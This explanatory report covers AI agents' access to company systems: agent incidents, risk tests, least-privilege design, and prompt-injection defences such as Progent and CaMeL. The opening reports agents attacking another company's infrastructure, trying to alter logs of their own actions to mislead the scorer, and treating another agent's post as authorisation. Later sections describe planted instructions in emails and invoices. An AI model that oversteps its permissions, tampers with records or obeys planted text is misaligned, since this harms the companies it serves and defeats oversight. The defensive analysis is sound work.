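In the Hugging Face case, some of the tasks were accidentally impossible, and the agents that started looking for a way to cheat were usually the ones given those tasks. OpenAI says that none of its models had ever solved 198 of the 898 tasks, and that those 198 made up 93% of the tasks discussed on the message board. The company had also left out the safeguards it applies to released products and had not run its monitoring on these tests. In a test it built afterwards, the tendency to attack infrastructure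 fell more than a hundredfold when the models ran with ChatGPT's instructions and software.

Adrien Carreira, who helped write Hugging Face's technical account, told Fortune (2026) that the agent "wasn't trying to break things" and had behaved somewhat cautiously while it mapped out what it could do. This is consistent with the agents not wanting to cause damage, but it doesn't mean they had misunderstood where the limits were.

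The evidence on that question is fairly strong because the investigators could read the reasoning the models wrote while they worked. Text written before an action is better evidence than the explanation PocketOS's agent gave afterwards, although it may still be an incomplete record of what led to the action. METR describes agents that recognised the attack as outside their assigned task and joined it anyway. Some also looked for ways to alter the records of their own actions because they expected the scorer to read them. They succeeded in roughly 7% of the transcripts METR evaluated, always on a small scale.

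That is deliberate evasion by any ordinary standard, and it matters to companies that rely on an agent's log to find out what the agent did. But METR's figures are approximate. Its investigators had six days on site and more than a thousand very long transcripts, and they left much of the reading to AI agents they describe as often unreliable.

Some agents read the board, wrote that the activity was unethical and did not join in. Another wrote that it should not harm a real company's systems, and paused. When a different agent posted "GO" with a six-minute deadline, the paused agent treated this as authorisation and carried on. This works like prompt injection, except that the text came from another copy of the same kind of model, not from an outsider. The agent followed an instruction about scope until something else in its prompt seemed to override it.

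### What is left of the claim

The claim that assistants can't act on their own is still partly correct. Models remain unreliable on long tasks, and they do worse on ordinary work than on METR's tidy software problems. The Hugging Face agents got in each other's way, ignored requests to stop, and spent days trying to get round a check that didn't exist. OpenAI itself describes the group as "not a perfectly coherent intelligence". A company has little reason to expect its office assistant to run a long and competent campaign against it.

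But those agents still got into another company's servers, and the weaknesses that reassured people in 2023 have partly reversed. An early agent that met an authorisation error couldn't work out how to proceed. In the Cornell experiments, agents that met an ordinary error often looked for another way in, and the PocketOS agent found a different credential. OpenAI says its agents rarely gave up even when a task appeared impossible, and that the ones that reasoned longest drove the incident. Persistence makes an agent useful on long tasks but also leads it to try things nobody has approved.

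A single agent's time horizon also understates what many agents can do together. METR found that the agents on the message board reached milestones none could have reached alone, partly because some ran experiments that risked failing their own tasks. Few companies run hundreds of agents on cyber-security problems with reduced safeguards, so an ordinary assistant is far less likely to do anything similar. But the PocketOS and Replit agents were commercial products doing ordinary work.

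The second argument, for setting limits early, has held up better. Metavert reports METR's current estimate that the 50% horizon doubles about every 129 days, compared with about seven months in the original study. At that rate it grows about sevenfold in a year. The trend may slow, and METR's suite can no longer measure the longest horizons. But a permission granted this year will probably still be in place after the supplier replaces the assistant's model, possibly more than once. A company that approved a connection because the model was too weak to misuse it would have to review that approval after each replacement.

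If an assistant can do enough with a company's payment system to be worth connecting, it can also make a payment that nobody asked for. The company loses little by not connecting an assistant that can't do anything complicated there. The usual objection to early limits, that they give up benefits to prevent a danger that may never come, is therefore hard to reconcile with the claim that models can't act on their own.

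## Deciding which systems to withhold

A company worried about what an agent might do in its payment system can limit the agent's permissions there or leave the system unconnected. Leaving a system unconnected would be excessive in most cases but is the better choice for a few systems, which the company should identify before it sets permissions for the others.

### The case for restriction

There is a case for withholding critical systems even from models that are neither malicious nor unusually capable, because agents sometimes take serious actions that nobody asked for, and nobody knows how often. A company can accept that uncertainty with an ordinary system, where it can learn what to fix from small mistakes, but an agent's first mistake with a critical system may ruin the company.

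Giving an agent direct control also adds less than it seems to. An agent that handles invoices spends most of its work reading them, matching them to orders and chasing missing details. A person can release the money in a few minutes. If the company leaves that step to a person, it loses a small part of the saving and avoids most of the worst-case harm.

Connecting a system too early is also a worse mistake than connecting it too late, because the company may lose something it can't recover. If it waits a year too long, it loses a year of savings but can still connect the system later, with better evidence and probably a better model. The NCSC's rule is to assume that an attacker can use every tool the model has. By that rule too, a company should withhold any system whose worst case it couldn't bear.

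So the burden of justification should fall on the person who wants the connection, not on the person who objects. The argument is weakest when the last step is the valuable one, such as cutting off an intruder at three in the morning.

### What the six agencies advise

The Australian Signals Directorate and its five partner agencies take a similar position in their guidance on agents, released on 1 May (Edwards, 2026, *US, Allies Issue Joint Guidance on Agentic AI System Security*). They recommend never giving an agent "broad or unrestricted access, especially to sensitive data or critical systems", and using agents only for low-risk and non-sensitive tasks. The second recommendation is stricter, because a company that follows it wouldn't let an agent run its payments even with a narrow credential.

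Their procurement example shows how broad access goes wrong. An organisation lets an agent approve purchases and correspond with suppliers. To avoid delays, it gives the agent broad access to its financial systems, email and contracts, and it reviews these permissions only when it first switches the agent on. Other agents gradually begin to rely on the procurement agent's output. An attacker then compromises a minor tool that the agent uses and gains all of the agent's privileges. The attacker changes contracts and approves payments without setting off an alert, because the logs show a trusted agent doing its job.

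In this example, the organisation rated the tool as low-risk, which it was until the agent that used it could also spend money. The tool then gave the attacker a way to influence payments, which nobody had intended. If a person had been required to approve payments, the attacker could still have altered contracts but would have had to get the money past someone the agent did not control.

The agencies made the example up and give no figures for how often such things happen, so their advice rests on judgement. The advice to use agents only for low-risk tasks is also hard to reconcile with the rest of their guidance, which recommends that several agents and a person jointly approve high-stakes actions. An organisation that followed the advice would have no such actions to approve. The agencies probably expect many organisations to use agents for riskier tasks than they advise. They also present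 the restriction as provisional, since they want organisations to put reversibility and containment ahead of efficiency "until security practices, evaluation methods and standards mature".

### Computers that run physical equipment

Operational technology means the computers that monitor or run physical equipment, such as a dam's gates, a water treatment plant or a building's fire controls. The main advice on connecting AI to it is *Principles for the Secure Integration of Artificial Intelligence in Operational Technology* (2025), by the American agency CISA and eight other agencies, from seven countries in all.

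The nine agencies conclude that AI such as language models "almost certainly should not be used to make safety decisions" for this equipment, where "safety" means physical safety. They reason that a model can invent a plausible but false answer. An operator who believes it may run the plant in an unsafe condition, damage equipment or stop production.

The agencies accept some uses of AI in plants. Some modern controllers already run small predictive models, trained on sensor readings, that detect faults or balance loads. Language models mostly work on the company's business networks, sometimes with data exported from the plant, and the agencies' advice would largely keep them there. The agencies advise operators to send data out of the equipment network instead of giving an AI system standing access to it. They also advise limiting AI's active control of equipment when no person is involved,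 partly because a model may respond too slowly for the process it controls, and making sure the plant can fall back on ordinary automation or manual operation.

In the agencies' worked example, a fictional operator wants AI to predict failures of an industrial generator 30 days ahead, cutting downtime by 25% and maintenance costs by 15%. The only risk listed is that the operator replaces parts too early. That loss is small because the system only makes recommendations. But a missed failure could be much worse if engineers had stopped inspecting the generator. The agencies warn elsewhere in the principles that staff who rely on AI may lose the skills to work without it.

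CISA and its partners state that the principles are voluntary and create no legal requirements.

### Rules with legal force

In the United States, the clearest binding limit on AI control applies to weapons. Defense Department Directive 3000.09, last updated in 2023, requires people to exercise "appropriate levels of human judgment" over the use of force. Arms Control Association's *U.S. Senate Panel Approves AI, Autonomous Weapons Rules* (2026) notes that the phrase has lacked a clear definition. The directive may also change soon. Emil Michael, the under secretary for research and engineering, told senators in May 2026 that it "absolutely needs updating", according to The Cipher Brief's *AI, Autonomous Weapons, and the Pentagon's $55 Billion Bet on Future War*. He cited new threats and the lessons of fighting in Iran.

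In June, the Senate Armed Services Committee approved a draft of the annual defence bill that would turn the human-judgement rule into law. Operators would have to be able to supervise a weapon, stop it and take manual control. The draft would also ban the use of AI for any decision to launch or detonate a nuclear weapon, but it wouldn't ban AI from nuclear targeting, as a separate bill would have done.

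As far as the reporting shows, none of this had become law by late 2026. The House passed its version of the defence bill on 22 July, but a Senate vote to begin debate had failed on 14 July (MeriTalk, *House Passes FY 2027 Defense Policy Bill, Sends NDAA to Senate*). *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026) reports that on 1 December members of Congress were still pushing to put chip export controls into the year-end defence bill. Senator Jack Reed, whose bill with Chris Coons supplied most of the committee's text on AI, is in line to chair the committee from January (Greenberg Traurig, *Defense Readout*, 2026), so the proposal may return even if this bill fails.

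International rules are further off. In November, 128 countries agreed in Geneva to "elaborate" an instrument on autonomous weapons by 2028. Banner and Backbone's *No Binding Killer-Robot Rules Before 2028. The U.S. Wanted Slower Talks* notes that the instrument may not be legally binding.

American policy on infrastructure has so far favoured voluntary measures. President Trump's executive order of 2 June rules out mandatory licensing of AI models and invites developers to share the most capable ones with the government before release, according to National Law Review's *White House Issues Executive Order Targeting Frontier AI Models* (2026). Varona's *Proposed AI Bill Lets DHS Hit 'Kill Switch' On Risky Systems* (2026) reports a stricter July proposal that would let the Department of Homeland Security shut down AI systems that could cause "catastrophic harm". Both deal with AI systems themselves,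 not with what a water company may connect to its pumps.

After the Hugging Face break-in, several banks tightened the controls on their in-house agents, for example by separating the agents from critical systems and keeping passwords and activity records out of their reach. Hindustan Times' *US banks tighten AI agent controls after OpenAI and Hugging Face incidents* attributes this to unnamed sources.

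### Four tests for a system

The six agencies suggest classifying an agent's actions by their potential impact, likelihood and reversibility. Likelihood is the hardest to estimate, so a company can start with four questions that don't depend on it: whether anyone can undo the action, how far the harm would spread, how quickly someone would notice, and whether software without a model can do the job.

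PocketOS got its records back from copies that its founder didn't know about, so he could not have counted on undoing the deletion when it happened. A company should answer yes to the first question only if its own staff have practised the reversal, for instance by restoring a database from a backup that the agent can't touch. Nobody can reverse a disclosure, so a tool that only reads medical records fails this test if the agent has any way to send text out.

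The approver has to list everything that relies on the system, including other agents, to judge how far harm could spread. The six agencies describe a customer-support agent whose owner gave a third-party scheduling component broad access. An attacker who compromised the component could use the agent's account-management functions and then reach neighbouring agents that handled billing and refunds. Harm to outsiders, such as people affected by a power cut, deserves extra weight because they never agreed to the risk and don't share in the saving.

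An hour's delay in noticing a mistake is fine for a wrong calendar entry but far too long for a deletion that takes nine seconds. CISA and its partners warn that when AI directly influences equipment, problems can escalate before operators notice them. Some harm is also hard to notice because it looks like success. The six agencies give the hypothetical example of an agent whose job is to keep a system running for as long as possible. It turns off security updates because they require restarts. The running time improves, and the company may only find out when an intruder gets in through a hole that an update would have closed.

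The fourth question can make the others unnecessary. Both groups of agencies tell organisations to consider simpler solutions first, and the six add that a company could drop a repetitive task that has little value. Ordinary software can compare an invoice's supplier, amount and order number with the company's records and pay it when all three match. Instructions hidden in the invoice's text can't make the software do anything else. It can't process an invoice with a missing order number and a note apologising for the omission, but it can pass that invoice to a person, or to an agent that drafts a query to the supplier.

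Here are the tests applied to some actions in an imaginary company that also runs a small water plant.

| Action | Can anyone undo it? | How far would harm spread? | How fast would anyone notice? | Can ordinary software do it? | Decision |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Draft replies from public product pages | Yes, until a person sends them | One customer | Before sending | Only for standard questions | Connect |
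| Refund small orders to the original card | Usually | Limited by a daily total | Within a day | For clear cases | Connect, with the limit enforced outside the model |
| Pay a new supplier | Often not | The company's cash | Perhaps weeks, when the real supplier complains | The matching, yes | Withhold, and let the agent prepare the payment |
| Delete old backups | No | Every department | Perhaps only when somebody needs one | Yes, on a schedule | Withhold |
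| Change a pump's settings | Not its physical effects | The plant's customers | Possibly after the damage | Yes, the existing controller | Withhold, and export readings |

Failing the first two tests is usually enough reason to withhold a system, since noticing a disaster quickly doesn't help much if nobody can reverse it. A system that fails only the third probably needs better monitoring. Without a daily limit, the system in the refund row could easily become one to withhold, because an agent can issue thousands of small refunds before anybody looks at the total.

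### How many clean years would be enough

The tests leave out how likely the worst case is. Suppose an agent with full access to a payment system saves a company 40,000 a year, and the worst it could do would cost 20 million. On average, the connection saves money only if the yearly chance of the worst case is below 40,000 / 20,000,000, or 0.2%.

The company would like to show from experience that the chance is lower. If the chance of the disaster in any year is *p*, the chance of *n* years without one is (1 − *p*)^*n*. To find the highest *p* that is still reasonably consistent with a clean record, statisticians set this equal to 5%:

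(1 − *p*)^*n* = 0.05

Taking logarithms gives *n* × ln(1 − *p*) = ln(0.05), which is about −3. When *p* is small, ln(1 − *p*) is about −*p*, so *p* is about 3/*n*. By this *rule of three*, a company with *n* clean years can say with 95% confidence that the yearly chance is no higher than about 3/*n*, because a higher chance would have produced such a record less than 5% of the time.

To bring 3/*n* down to 0.2%, *n* has to be 1,500 deployment-years, where ten similar agents running for a year count as ten. Even after 100 clean deployment-years, the bound is still 3%. A 3% annual chance of losing 20 million means an average loss of 600,000 a year, or 15 times the saving.

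The bound is a limit on how bad the agent could still be, given its record. An agent with 100 clean years may well have a true chance of disaster far below 3%, but the record alone isn't enough to establish that. After one disaster, the bound rises to about 4.7/*n*, and the company would need a record of nearly 2,400 years in total.

The rule also assumes several things that are unlikely to hold for agents.

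- The chance is the same every year. But suppliers replace models, and a record earned by one model says much less about the next. Attackers may also leave a product alone until enough companies use it to make an attack worthwhile.
- The deployments are independent. A supplier with 1,500 customers could collect 1,500 deployment-years in a single year, but if all of them run the same model with the same flaw, the clean record is closer to one observation than to 1,500.
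- The deployments are alike. Clean years in a shop that caps refunds tell a bank little about an agent that can move millions.
- Somebody would have noticed a failure and reported it. In the procurement example, the organisation might count the year of the theft as a clean one.

The break-even point favors the agent because it counts a 0.2% chance of losing 20 million as equal to a sure loss of 40,000. That may suit a very large company, but not one that the loss would bankrupt. It also leaves out smaller accidents and any harm to other people that the company doesn't pay for. If the true worst case is 100 million, the break-even chance falls to 0.04% and the number of clean years needed rises to 7,500.

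A company can get evidence faster by dividing the disaster into steps and testing each one. Suppose the agent has at most a 2% chance of attempting a ruinous payment in a given year, and a separate check misses at most 5% of such payments. If the two failures are unrelated, the yearly chance of the disaster is at most 0.02 × 0.05, or 0.1%. By the rule of three, supporting the first figure takes 150 years without an attempt, but supporting the second takes only 60 trials in which the check catches the payment. A team can get that second set of evidence in an afternoon if the trials are realistic. However, the failures may be related, because an attacker who has taken over the agent may be able to get past the check too.

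The other way is to make the disaster smaller. If the bank caps the agent's total payments at 200,000 a year, the break-even chance rises to 20%, and about 15 clean years are enough. The company could also run 15 similar agents for one year, although a shared flaw would weaken the result. A cap on each payment wouldn't be enough, because the agent could make many payments.

### Objections

The most obvious objection is the lost benefit, since a rule limiting agents to low-risk tasks would, taken literally, forbid much of what large companies already do. Hindustan Times reports that all the major US banks use agents in areas such as wealth management and payments. But much of the useful work in those areas is reversible. According to PYMNTS's *2025* (2025), banks and payment companies were placing agents at the end of 2025 in jobs close to the handling of money, such as matching invoices and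 sorting disputes, "where errors are visible and reversible". This in effect applies the first and third tests and preserves a good part of the benefit.

People also make catastrophic mistakes, and few companies require 1,500 clean years of a payments clerk, so the calculation should count only the danger the agent adds. Suppose the clerk has a 0.1% chance of causing the same disaster in a year. If the agent would replace the clerk, it breaks even at 0.3%, and the requirement falls to 1,000 clean years. But companies have long experience of how clerks fail, and they have set limits to guard against those failures, such as second signatures. They can use the same limits on an agent.

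Old systems also fail without AI. *US senators warn White House that AI-enabled cyber threats are outpacing defences* (2026) describes a week of outages in November that included a halt to US air travel, which the country's top homeland security official blamed on ageing computers. Keeping agents out of a badly maintained system does not fix it, but an agent could still help to repair it by reading the old code and proposing changes that engineers test on a copy.

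Defenders have a stronger objection, because they may not have time to wait for a person. The SC Media commentary *The government must designate AI as critical infrastructure sooner rather than later* argues that AI can make unauthorised changes across systems faster than a security team can find and reverse them, and that organisations shouldn't pause their adoption of AI. The two senators who wrote to the White House wanted both faster deployment of defensive AI and strong security standards for autonomous agents, so they did not treat speed as a reason to drop the limits.

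Much defensive work doesn't need control of the critical system. An agent can search a copy of the software for flaws, but finding them may not be the slow part. Broadband Breakfast's *Gatekeeping by AI Frontier Labs Could Leave Critical Infrastructure Exposed* (2026) reports a June panel at which Vaibhav Garg of Comcast said that defenders also have to validate the findings, decide which matter most and apply the repairs at scale, and that many organisations lack the capacity. Small and rural telecom providers struggle most.

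Where speed is essential, as in blocking an attack in progress, the tests may allow direct action. Disconnecting an office laptop is easy to undo and affects one person, who notices immediately. Disconnecting a machine that a hospital ward depends on can hurt a patient before anybody reconnects it. So a security agent could be allowed to disconnect the first kind of machine but only raise an alarm about the second.

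Staff shortages make it harder to keep people involved. At a conference in Washington on 21 October 2026, Ajay Phogat of US Customs and Border Protection said that a human always has to be in the loop. Rudolf Rojas, a security lead at the Agriculture Department, doubted that agencies could keep a person involved at every step, given cutbacks and limited contract support. He wanted tools to do the work and report back, with their privileges restricted and their activity continuously monitored (MeriTalk, 2026).

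They disagreed more about supervision than about access. Rojas also said he would not want to give an agent his own privileges, because today's models aren't mature enough without a lot of protection around them. His worry about staffing is a good argument for withholding the most dangerous systems. If an agent takes 300 actions a day and a person needs two minutes to check each one, checking takes ten hours, and nobody will do it properly. If only five of those actions require a withheld system, a person can do those in a few minutes and the company can monitor the rest.

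The last objection is that people will connect the tools anyway, as bank customers already have. According to Mother Jones' *Banks are struggling to protect customers from their own AI agents* (2026), leading US banks found unapproved agents operating inside customers' accounts, sometimes independently of the customers' instructions. The customers had given their login details to an assistant or a data-sharing service, although most banks' guidelines require people to log in themselves. One senior official said banks struggled to distinguish agents that customers had authorised from agents that had gone rogue.

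Fong's opinion column *Rogue AI agents in bank accounts spark Wall Street security crackdown* says that some agents called the banks' customer service lines unprompted and attempted unauthorised transactions. He thinks customers may have to bear any losses, since sharing a password breaks the banks' terms. Employees could also share their work passwords with agents, and a written ban would do little to stop them and might encourage them to hide it.

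Several banks blocked outside agents, and many allowed certain AI tools limited read-only access. This works better because the banks control the accounts and don't have to rely on every customer obeying a rule. A company can likewise set its payment system to refuse automated logins, while offering staff an approved connection that lets an assistant read invoices. Neither measure prevents an employee from pasting a customer list into a personal assistant at home.

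### A ban, read-only access or advice

A company that doesn't want an agent to control a system has three main options. It can ban the agent from the system or give it a read-only credential. It can also keep the agent out but let a person ask the agent for advice, decide which advice to accept and act on it.

| Option | What the agent can do | What can still go wrong | What the company gives up |
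|---|---|---|---|
| Ban | Nothing in that system | People's own mistakes, and unofficial connections | The whole saving |
| Read-only access | Search, compare and warn | Leaks of anything it can read, and false reports | The automatic last step |
| Advice that a person carries out | Recommend actions from what the person shows it | The person follows false advice or stops checking it | The person's time on every action |

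Read-only access suits data that would do little harm if it leaked, such as most readings from a generator. CISA and its partners warn that measurements can reveal what a plant is doing, so even these readings may need some protection.

Limiting a model to advice works well for payments and changes to equipment, where a person with some knowledge can tell a sensible proposal from a bad one. It offers little more protection than direct control when the person can't judge the proposals or has too many to read. In a control room, false advice can be as dangerous as a wrong action.

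Full access should be compared with the best of these options. Suppose the agent in the earlier example would save 25,000 a year with read-only access, instead of 40,000 with full access. Control of the payments then adds only 15,000 a year but carries the whole risk of losing 20 million. The break-even chance of that loss falls to 0.075% a year, and the company would need about 4,000 years without a loss to show that the agent's risk is that low.

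Read-only access can still lead to a leak. If a leak of the payment records would cost 2 million, a saving of 25,000 a year justifies the access only if the chance of a leak is at most 1.25% a year. Showing that the chance is that low would take 240 years without a leak. That is far more evidence than one company can collect, so the decision has to rest on what the records contain and whether the agent can send anything out. The agent should have no access to a store of passwords, because just reading them would be a disaster.

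## Granting narrow permissions for the rest

A company that keeps its agents out of its most critical systems still has to connect them to a mailbox, shared files and a calendar. It must decide how much of each an agent can access, which is an old question in computer security.

### An old rule and five levels

*The Protection of Information in Computer Systems* (Saltzer and Schroeder, 1975) sets out eight principles for computers that several people share. One of them, least privilege, is that every program and every user should work with "the least set of privileges necessary to complete the job". The main reason is to limit the damage from accidents and errors, like the one in which PocketOS lost its database.

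In their airline example, a reservation agent may make and cancel bookings for people whose names they can supply. A boarding agent may also print the full passenger list, but only for their own flights.

Two of their other principles matter as much for agents. A system should list what it permits, not what it forbids. A mistake in a list of permissions usually causes a refusal, which somebody notices quickly, while a mistake in a list of prohibitions allows something that should be blocked and may go unnoticed. The system should also check every access, not only the first.

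Least privilege is harder to apply to an agent than to an ordinary program. A program uses the same resources every day, so an administrator can list them, but an agent chooses its tools as it goes. Surapani, Kakitapelli and colleagues (2026) note in *Authorization Architectures for Tool-Using AI Agents* that this tempts developers to give agents a broad set of tools at the start. They recommend limits at five levels. Suppose an employee asks the office assistant to find a paper supplier's unpaid invoice and draft an answer to the supplier's reminder.

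| Level | A limit for this task |
|---|---|
| Which tools the model can see | Mail search, payment lookup and drafts, but no sending and no web |
| Whether this step needs the tool | Payment lookup only after the assistant has found the reminder |
| Which arguments it may supply | This supplier's messages and invoices only |
| How much data comes back | Invoice number, amount and status, without bank details |
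| What a sub-agent inherits | Read access to the one attached file |

Companies that only shorten the list of tools get less protection than they may expect, because one general email tool can still send any text to any address. Limiting the data a tool returns also protects the company, because the assistant can't leak an account number it never received, and an instruction planted in a field the tool leaves out never reaches the model.

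A *sub-agent* is an agent that another agent starts to do part of its job. Surapani and colleagues describe a user who lets an assistant summarise invoices. One message contains hostile text asking for a payment. The assistant passes the request to a finance sub-agent without mentioning that the user allowed only reading, and the sub-agent, which has a valid credential, pays. One remedy is a credential that its holder can restrict but not extend. With a design called macaroons, the assistant can limit its credential to one folder, ten minutes or a single use, for example, before passing it on.

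Limits on individual tools don't stop an assistant from combining facts it is allowed to read. A personal assistant with access to somebody's calendar, location, email and contacts can work out relationships that don't appear in any one of them. Surapani and colleagues list this among the main unsolved problems.

### Hiding a tool until the task needs it

An agent can't misuse a tool it never sees. Iyer and Babu (2026), in *Capability Minimization as a Safety Primitive*, tested software that keeps risky tools off an agent's list until the task calls for them. They labelled each of the 100 calendar, email and file tools in a simulated library as low, medium or high risk, based on whether its effects were reversible, were visible to outsiders or involved money.

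Their software shows the model a risky tool only under two conditions. The tool must be on the best route to the user's goal, and the software counts risk against a route when choosing the best one. A trusted step must also have established a particular fact, such as the confirmed recipient of an email. If the user asks only for a summary of an email, the software doesn't show the model the sending tool.

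They then planted instructions in emails and files. In the main experiment the agent was a simple program that obeyed every planted instruction if it could see the necessary tool, so no real model could do worse. Every attack succeeded when the agent could see all the tools, and also when it could see only the ten that best matched the request. When the software showed only the tools needed next, without considering risk, 25% of attacks succeeded. With the two conditions, none did. The results were the same 25% and 0% for seven commercial and open models.

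At the recommended setting, the agent still completed every task. When the penalty for risk was lower, the software sometimes chose a short route through a risky tool and stopped because the tool was still locked. At that setting, half of the tasks that needed a risky tool failed.

The result is less reassuring for tasks that involve sending something. In Iyer and Babu's worked example, the sending tool becomes available right after the agent reads the email it is answering, so any hostile text in that email would already be in the prompt. They acknowledge that the method doesn't check a tool's arguments once the tool is available. It also fails completely if planted text can set the "recipient confirmed" fact. They built the benchmark themselves and it is simulated, so it tests the method's logic better than its performance in a real office.

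### Giving each agent its own identity

Saltzer and Schroeder called anyone or anything that can hold permissions a *principal*, and described it as the unit of accountability. If an assistant logs in as the employee who uses it, the two share one principal on the mail server. The company can't tell from the server's records which of them sent a strange message, and can't block the assistant without also blocking the employee.

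Each agent should have its own identity. Surapani and colleagues propose recording with it who operates the agent, whom the agent acts for, which tools it may use and when its authority ends. They would have the company suspend or retire an agent rather than delete its record, because somebody may need the record after an incident. They also propose requiring a new approval when an agent's tools change.

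The type of credential matters too. A fixed API key works for whoever holds it. An OAuth token is limited to its *scopes*, which are named permissions such as reading files or sending email, but a scope for sending email doesn't specify the recipients or the purpose. A workload identity proves which running program is calling, but not on whose behalf. Surapani and colleagues conclude that no single type is enough and that systems have to combine them.

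They favour giving the agent a permanent identity and short-lived permissions, which the system issues when an action needs them. The agent needs an initial credential to request the others. This credential should prove only which program is calling and grant no access by itself.

Short lifetimes would have helped in both the PocketOS and Drift cases. If Crane's token had expired when he finished with it, the agent couldn't have used it when it found it in the file. If Drift's tokens had lasted an hour, the attacker would have had to keep returning to Drift's systems for new ones. That might have been possible, but it would have given the company more chances to notice. An expiry time doesn't limit what an attacker can do with a token during that first hour. Limiting the number of uses helps with that, since a credential that works for only one refund can't be used to issue a thousand.

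Standards for expressing such limits are incomplete. Surapani and colleagues describe two extensions to OAuth, one for attaching details of a particular transaction to a request and the other for acting on somebody's behalf across several services. A draft standard for AI agents treats them as programs with delegated authority and would preserve the user's identity throughout. An early proposal, the Agent Identity Protocol, would give each call over the Model Context Protocol a chain of tokens that records who delegated what. None of these gives services a common way to express a task's purpose, so a mail server still can't check whether the user wanted a particular email sent.

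### Checking every call against a policy: Progent

Surapani and colleagues compare six places where software can check a tool call, from next to the model to inside the service that carries out the action. A check close to the model has more information about the task but is easier to bypass. A check inside the service, such as a bank or mail server, is hard to bypass but often has access only to the credential. They recommend using several checks in a row.

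*Progent* (Shi, He and colleagues, 2025) places software between the agent and its tools to check each call against a policy. The policy is a list of rules, each of which names a tool, allows or forbids it, and can set conditions on the arguments, such as a particular recipient or a maximum amount. For each call, the software tests that tool's prohibitions first, then its permissions, and the first rule whose conditions fit decides whether the call goes through. If none fits, the software blocks the call and returns an error message with an instruction to try something else. No model is involved in this decision, so repeating a blocked call gets the same refusal.

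A fixed list of rules would allow too much in some tasks and too little in others, so a language model writes a new policy for each task and revises it as the agent works. In Shi and colleagues' example, a user asks the agent to carry out the actions in an email titled "TODOs for the week".

1. The first policy allows only a search for that email.
2. The email asks for a summary of recent messages, posted to the user's own account on Slack. The model proposes a policy that also allows reading email, looking up the user's Slack details and posting there.
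3. The lookup returns the user's Slack name, alice. The next policy allows Slack messages to alice and nobody else.
4. The agent reads 20 recent emails, and one contains a planted instruction to forward the inbox to a stranger. The agent tries to do so. No rule allows sending email, so the software blocks the call.
5. The agent posts the summary to alice and finishes the task.

The second step gives the agent more power and the third gives it less. Progent treats these changes differently. Let *A*(*P*) be the set of all calls that policy *P* allows. A new policy *P*′ takes effect automatically only if

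*A*(*P*′) ⊆ *A*(*P*),

meaning that it allows nothing the old one blocked. To test this, Progent uses an *SMT solver*, a program that determines whether any values can satisfy a set of logical conditions. The solver looks for a call that the new policy would allow and the old one would block. For the change in the third step, there is no such call. For the change in the second step, it finds one immediately, for instance any Slack message, and the change then needs approval. So a planted instruction that fools the policy-writing model still can't widen the agent's permissions without an approval.

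On AgentDojo, 39.9% of attacks succeeded against the unprotected agent and 1.0% once Progent was in place. On a second test, ASB, the rate was 70.3% without Progent and 3.9% with it. Shi and colleagues report that the agents completed about as many ordinary tasks as before.

In these runs, however, the system approved every widening automatically to simulate a careless user. That was a fair choice, but it means the solver's guarantee contributed nothing to the 1.0%, which mostly measures how well GPT-4o writes policies. Attacks succeeded 2.5% of the time when the first policy never changed, and none succeeded when a person reviewed the first policy and every widening. Only 6% of changes were widenings, so such a review wouldn't take much time. Most of the remaining failures on ASB came from attack tools whose names and descriptions closely resembled those of legitimate tools.

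The planted attacks came from the benchmarks, and fixed attacks make a defence look stronger than it is. *Extending the Formalism and Theoretical Foundations of Cryptography to AI* (2026) also criticises Progent because people make mistakes when they write policies by hand, and because hostile text in a tool's result may lead to a looser policy. The second criticism seems to concern a version without the solver's check, but it still applies to any company that sets Progent to approve looser policies automatically.

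### Fixing the plan before reading anything: CaMeL

Progent's policy can change after the agent has read a stranger's text. CaMeL, published by Google DeepMind researchers in 2025, fixes the sequence of actions before the agent reads such text. It builds on a two-model design that Simon Willison proposed in 2023. In *CaMeL offers a promising new direction for mitigating prompt injection attacks*, Willison (2025) explains CaMeL with the example of a user who asks an assistant to find Bob's address in the last email and send him a reminder about tomorrow's meeting.

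1. A *privileged* model reads only the user's request. It writes a short program in a restricted form of Python that fetches the last email, extracts Bob's address and sends the reminder to that address.
2. An interpreter, which is ordinary software, runs the program and fetches the email.
3. A *quarantined* model reads the email. It has no tools, and it must return an email address and nothing else.
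4. The interpreter stores the address with a tag recording that it came from the email.
5. Before sending, the interpreter applies the company's rule for email. If the address is on a trusted list, the reminder goes out. Otherwise the software asks the user.

An instruction planted in the email can't add a step, because the model that wrote the steps never reads the email. Willison's original design already had this protection. But an attacker could still make the quarantined model return the wrong address, and the reminder would go to the attacker. The tags are there to catch that substituted address.

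According to *CaMeLoT* (2026), each tag records both where a value came from and who may read it. This allows rules that Progent can't easily express. A Progent rule can limit email to known contacts, but it doesn't account for whether the body of the message came from a public brochure or the payment records. With CaMeL, the company can tag everything from the payment records as readable only by finance staff, and the tag carries over to any summary made from them. The design also improves privacy, because the company that supplies the privileged model receives only the user's request, and a smaller model on the user's own machine can do the reading.

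*The LLMbda Calculus* (2026) describes a similar system, FIDES, which also labels data by origin and blocks its use in sensitive actions. Its developers included an exception for values with very few possibilities, such as yes or no, because an attacker can't do much with one such answer, but they left it off in their own tests. A company should consider which questions the exception would cover before switching it on, since a wrong answer to "Is this invoice approved?" could still do harm.

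CaMeL's developers write that it doesn't fully solve prompt injection, because users have to write and maintain the rules and may tire of answering questions. It can also fail at tasks that an unprotected agent would finish. Li and colleagues, who built the rival system ToolFence, ran CaMeL on AgentDojo with the model Qwen3-max. No attack succeeded, but the agent completed only 43.1% of ordinary tasks, about a third fewer than the 66.3% it completed without any defence.

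*Can CaMeLs Talk?* (2026) calls the loss in task completion comparatively modest. Part of the difference may come from the model. CaMeL's planner must write a correct program without seeing the data, and Li and colleagues used Qwen3-max for both roles. *Can CaMeLs Talk?* predicts that the loss will shrink as models get better at planning and writing code. A company considering CaMeL should test it on its own tasks with its own model before relying on either assessment.

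### The successors of 2026

Two of the newer designs extend CaMeL. *CaMeLoT* is designed to verify a plan with formal logic before it runs, whereas CaMeL applies its rules at each tool call. *Can CaMeLs Talk?* covers several agents that pass data to one another. If someone plants an instruction in a database, both the agent that queries the database and the agent that coordinates the work treat the text as untrusted.

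ToolFence lets the agent choose each step based on the last result, as usual, but checks where each sensitive argument came from. Before the agent reads anything, a separate model turns the user's request into a set of permissions. Each permission specifies a tool, how many times the agent may use it, and a condition for every argument. An argument may have to match the user's request exactly or come from a particular earlier step, or it may take any value.

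Suppose a user asks the agent to pay $100 to the recipient named in a bill, and an attacker plants a message directing the same payment to another account. The tool and the amount are allowed, so a list of permitted tools would let the payment through. ToolFence refuses it because the recipient didn't come from the bill. If the attacker had forged the bill, the payment would pass this check. If the agent needs a permission that the first model didn't foresee, another model reviews the request without seeing the rest of the conversation.

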